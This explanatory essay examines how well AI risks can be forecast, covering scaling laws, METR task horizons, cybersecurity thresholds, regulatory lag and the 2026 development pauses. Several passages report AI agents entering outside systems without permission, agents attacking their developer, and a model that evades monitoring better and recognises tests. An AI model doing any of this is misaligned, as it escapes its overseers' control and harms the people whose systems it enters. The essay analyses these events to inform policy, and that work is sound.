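A false alarm does less harm when people have a good alternative. Consumers lost little when regulators restricted irradiated food, because better hygiene could also make food safe. Regulators could ban CFCs from most spray cans before the science was certain, because other gases and pumps worked nearly as well. Halting all biological research to avoid a mirror bacterium would sacrifice far more than halting only the steps that lead to one.

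### Dangers averted and dangers that never existed

If people take precautions and nothing happens, they cannot tell from the outcome whether the precautions worked or the danger was never real. One of the 88 alleged false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer, which a book dismissed as late as 1994, after the Montreal Protocol had begun to reduce emissions.

Scientists can show that the ozone danger was real because some of the damage happened anyway, over Antarctica, where they could measure the chlorine and the ozone loss together. Those measurements let them check the models they use to calculate what would have happened without a treaty.

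Biologists tested whether recombinant DNA was as dangerous as they had feared by relaxing the rules for it in stages. They began with the experiments that seemed safest, watched for harm, and loosened the rules further when none appeared. By 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on the work. This approach could show that the danger was small only because a mistake at any stage would probably have done limited harm.

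Nobody could safely test mirror bacteria in this way, since a single escape might be impossible to reverse. Researchers can instead expose immune cells to mirror-image molecules and check whether ordinary bacteria survive on the few nutrients a mirror cell could use. These experiments might show that the danger is smaller than Adamala and her colleagues fear, but if they don't, and nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, no outbreak will confirm the warning.

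## Measurements of AI systems: what could be predicted and how much warning there was

Historians can date the warnings about fission and CFCs because those events are over, but researchers are measuring AI systems while companies are still building them. Forecasts about these systems can therefore prove right or wrong within months. Most of the systems are language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text.

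### Training loss follows a smooth curve

Developers track a language model's training by its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the piece that actually comes next, usually a word or part of one, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always assigned the right piece a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, found that loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version in 2022:

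L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. Increasing N and D cannot bring the loss below 1.69. Each row of the table needs about 100 times as much computation as the row above it.

| Parameters | Text pieces | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |
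| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 |

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A language model has billions of strongly interdependent parts, so complexity in either sense doesn't prevent accurate forecasts of its average performance. Similarly, the overall pattern of blackouts is much easier to predict than any single blackout.

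*AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) had improved, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. It would be an incomplete measure, because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, mostly happens after the stage of training that the loss describes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning.

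### The debate on emergent abilities

A government wants to know what a model can do, which is hard to infer from its loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as abilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly once size or computing power passes a threshold. If dangerous abilities emerged like this, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

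Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage created by the way researchers score tests. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a task has several steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and the model has to get all of them right:

| Chance of success at each step | Whole task, 10 steps | Whole task, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
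| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The chance of getting each step right rises gradually, but the score on the 50-step task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming.

That would not make harm easy to predict. A computer attack that fails at the last step has still failed, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Because every step has to succeed, a small error about single steps becomes a large one about the whole task. A forecaster who expects a 95% success rate at each step when the true rate is 99% will be wrong by 30 percentage points on the ten-step task and by 53 on the 50-step one. Complexity, in the sense of many parts, reduces predictability fairly directly here, although the parts are steps in the task and not components of the AI system. The effect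 is weaker if a model can notice and correct its mistakes, as newer ones increasingly do.

Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, on two sets of exam questions. Performance still improved only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

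### How many tasks follow a trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier project to see how often a forecaster could extrapolate from small models to large ones. On 18 of the tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear trend, or had no trend.

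Lourie and colleagues used existing data from two projects, and small changes in method altered the results. When they measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the ranking of two sets of training data reversed on one task. A test of common sense showed an irregular pattern in one project and a clean trend in another. They expect that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable, so the 39% figure describes current practice, not a fixed limit.

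OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results but not others. It correctly predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. On another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

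Two papers from 2026 suggest the problem remains. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to extrapolate from past training runs because simple formulas don't capture the variety of patterns. It still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes more hopeful evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability, even across different model designs, if developers keep the training data the same. An outside regulator would find this relationship hard to use because companies change their data often and rarely publish it.

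### Task horizons

METR avoids some of these difficulties by looking for a trend across many tasks at once. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

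P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long an AI agent works on it, and agents usually finish faster than people do. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the chance of success can vary widely from one two-hour task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

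The first five figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

| Model | Release | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
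| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The growth is clearly fast, but estimates of its rate differ. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (roughly 207 days) since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A chart by Dror Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Several later estimates are close to four months, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for METR's update of November 2026.

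Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. The mix of tasks matters too, as METR acknowledges. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowing yet.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. If horizons double every four months, a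 factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. The check couldn't rule out that METR had tested the harder tasks on more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time as well.

A reasonable forecast from early 2026 was still too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the forecast, which was for a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours, the length of a work week. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast erred in the same direction as those of the expert panels.

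### The test suite reaches its limit

To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less and that much longer ones were needed. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The two ends are nearly four doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate.

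On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated task suite on 20 November. For the more than six months in between, the best-known public measure of AI ability could not show how far the strongest models had advanced. At a doubling every four months, the time horizon would have tripled in that time.

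Longer tasks are expensive to create. If three people each attempt 30 tasks of 100 hours, they need 9,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Each doubling of the task horizon doubles the hours needed. METR has partly relied on estimates of human times instead, and in January it had measured those times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Rapid progress therefore makes the warning system less accurate, however complex the models are.

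### What happens while a rule takes effect

Suppose lawmakers start work on a rule when the horizon is one work week, and the rule takes two years to apply. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows in those two years by a factor of

2^(24/d)

The table is arithmetic and assumes that each trend continues, which nobody can guarantee.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon when the rule applies | Time until the horizon is four weeks |
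|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 11-fold | 11 work weeks | 14 months |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 work weeks | 8 months |
| 89 days | About 300-fold | 300 work weeks, or some six years | 6 months |

The estimates of the horizon two years from now differ by a factor of 27, but the dates in the last column differ by only eight months. If a four-week horizon were dangerous, a rule that took two years to make would come too late under all three trends, because AI is improving quickly and lawmaking is slow. Resolving the dispute over the doubling time wouldn't change the decision, so the wide range of estimates doesn't make AI too unpredictable to regulate.

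No one has shown that danger begins when AI can complete four-week tasks, or tasks of any other length. A company might change little after its AI reaches that point, and a criminal might need AI to complete only a single two-hour task.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

AI companies have tried to define danger more directly. OpenAI's safety policy has two main levels for each kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems without human help.

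OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first Critical model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's statement that its latest model also meets the Critical threshold and is the first it has released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

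Outside experts were surprised as well. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports what happened:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
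| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every run that it finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 |

Unlike in earlier tests, the designers hadn't planted a route into this network, and the model found its own. The institute tested versions without the safeguards that the public models have. It had misjudged the timing, which was a serious error for planning because models went from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding within a few months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

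Governments can take years to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and most of its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before that date, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

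| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first High model to its first Critical model, in cybersecurity | About 7 months |
| Postponement of the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 months |
| Proposal of those duties to the date they apply | About 6½ years |
| OpenAI's announcement that Astra might be Critical to its confirmation | 25 days |

The postponement alone is more than twice as long as the interval between High and Critical. However, the high-risk duties concern how organisations use AI, and would do little to stop a model from breaking into networks. The AI Act has separate duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the Commission's powers to enforce them begin on 2 August 2026. By that measure the EU was a month early, though enforcement powers do not by themselves reduce risk.

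Companies can act much faster. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers when it announced the Critical level. This limit protects others only until a competitor releases something similar without safeguards. Nobody knows when that will happen, so the margin for this danger is still unknown.

### The evidence dilemma

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that don't work or aren't needed, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* also notes that waiting for perfect evidence isn't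 always possible and that acting without enough of it is risky.

Collingridge described a similar problem, but he expected people to know more about a technology as it matured. Evidence about AI can be out of date by the time it is published. A trial of models from the middle of 2025 may be published about seven months later, and at the four-month doubling rate the task horizon will have more than tripled by then. Critics can fairly say that the result is about old models, and the same objection will apply to the next trial.

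Secrecy adds to the delay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found three unreleased models inside Anthropic, all trained by October 2026, with the first finished in July. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* attributes the faster research that METR reported to these models, and reports that METR's own team had not expected it. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside access still depends on company policy. People inside a company can therefore have credible warning months before a government does.

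Governments could write a rule in advance that takes effect when a model crosses a stated threshold, which would shorten response time without a forecast of the date. But someone has to detect the crossing, which is difficult because a test suite can reach its limit, as METR's did, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

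### What the pauses of 2026 gained

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that they had no permission to enter. OpenAI had seen this kind of failure on a small scale in 2024, but neither company's safeguards prevented it.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models after another incident, and then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

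If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks. A two-week pause would make little difference to a rule that takes two years, since covering the whole period would take 52 such pauses. A pause is more useful for repairs that take days or weeks, such as closing a gap in a test network. Even for those repairs, the first pause may have been too short, because OpenAI had to stop again less than a month after it restarted its largest run.

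The longer delay didn't obviously produce a safer model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, soon after the planned date for GPT-6.1. The company's own assessment, which thezvi quotes, found the model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but better at evading monitoring in some of those tests. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The results might have been worse without the pauses, but no published evidence shows what would have happened.

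OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the company's response to an attack by its agents in July. This is one sign of a lasting effect, but it measures effort and doesn't show whether the work succeeded.

How much time a pause gains also depends on who takes part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading laboratories. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. If one company stops for two weeks and its rivals continue, society gains less than two weeks, and perhaps no time at all, before somebody builds the next dangerous model.

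### Why high scores may overstate the danger

All these measurements show what AI can do in a test, but a person who wants to cause harm has to do more than pass a test. The best evidence of the difference is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. Novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic code. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models.

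The trial found no statistically significant gain from the language models. About 5% of the participants who had them completed the central series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who didn't. But with roughly 150 participants and so few successes, the result doesn't rule out that language models more than double a novice's chance of completing the tasks, or that they reduce it.

The same kind of help made a clear difference in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, novices averaged 0.78 with a language model and 0.17 without. The exception was a test requiring long answers about viruses, on which the two groups did about equally well.

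The results may differ because laboratory work takes practical skills, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated, that are hard to learn from written advice. A government that relied only on the computer tests would have thought the danger was closer than it was. Both papers are from February 2026, and stronger models might help novices more.

Software research shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined AI performance on real work at two companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas the companies' estimates are for staff who know the work and would finish sooner.

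If ability at real work grew as fast as the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would be worth only five doublings, or 20 months. Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly. OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents completed alone are less clear:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's 80% standard is stricter, and progress can look slower by that standard because agents must also succeed at the awkward tasks.

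AI is also weaker at work whose results are hard to check. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and, according to Newsroom America, found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of the models met the standard it sets for employees. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so unrealistic, and its sample of people so small and biased, that the trend is almost no evidence of AI's effect on the world.

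That criticism is strongest for predictions about jobs and whole research projects. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked and try again many times, and needs no laboratory skills. The same rise in test scores may therefore come years before a biological danger but only months before a digital one.
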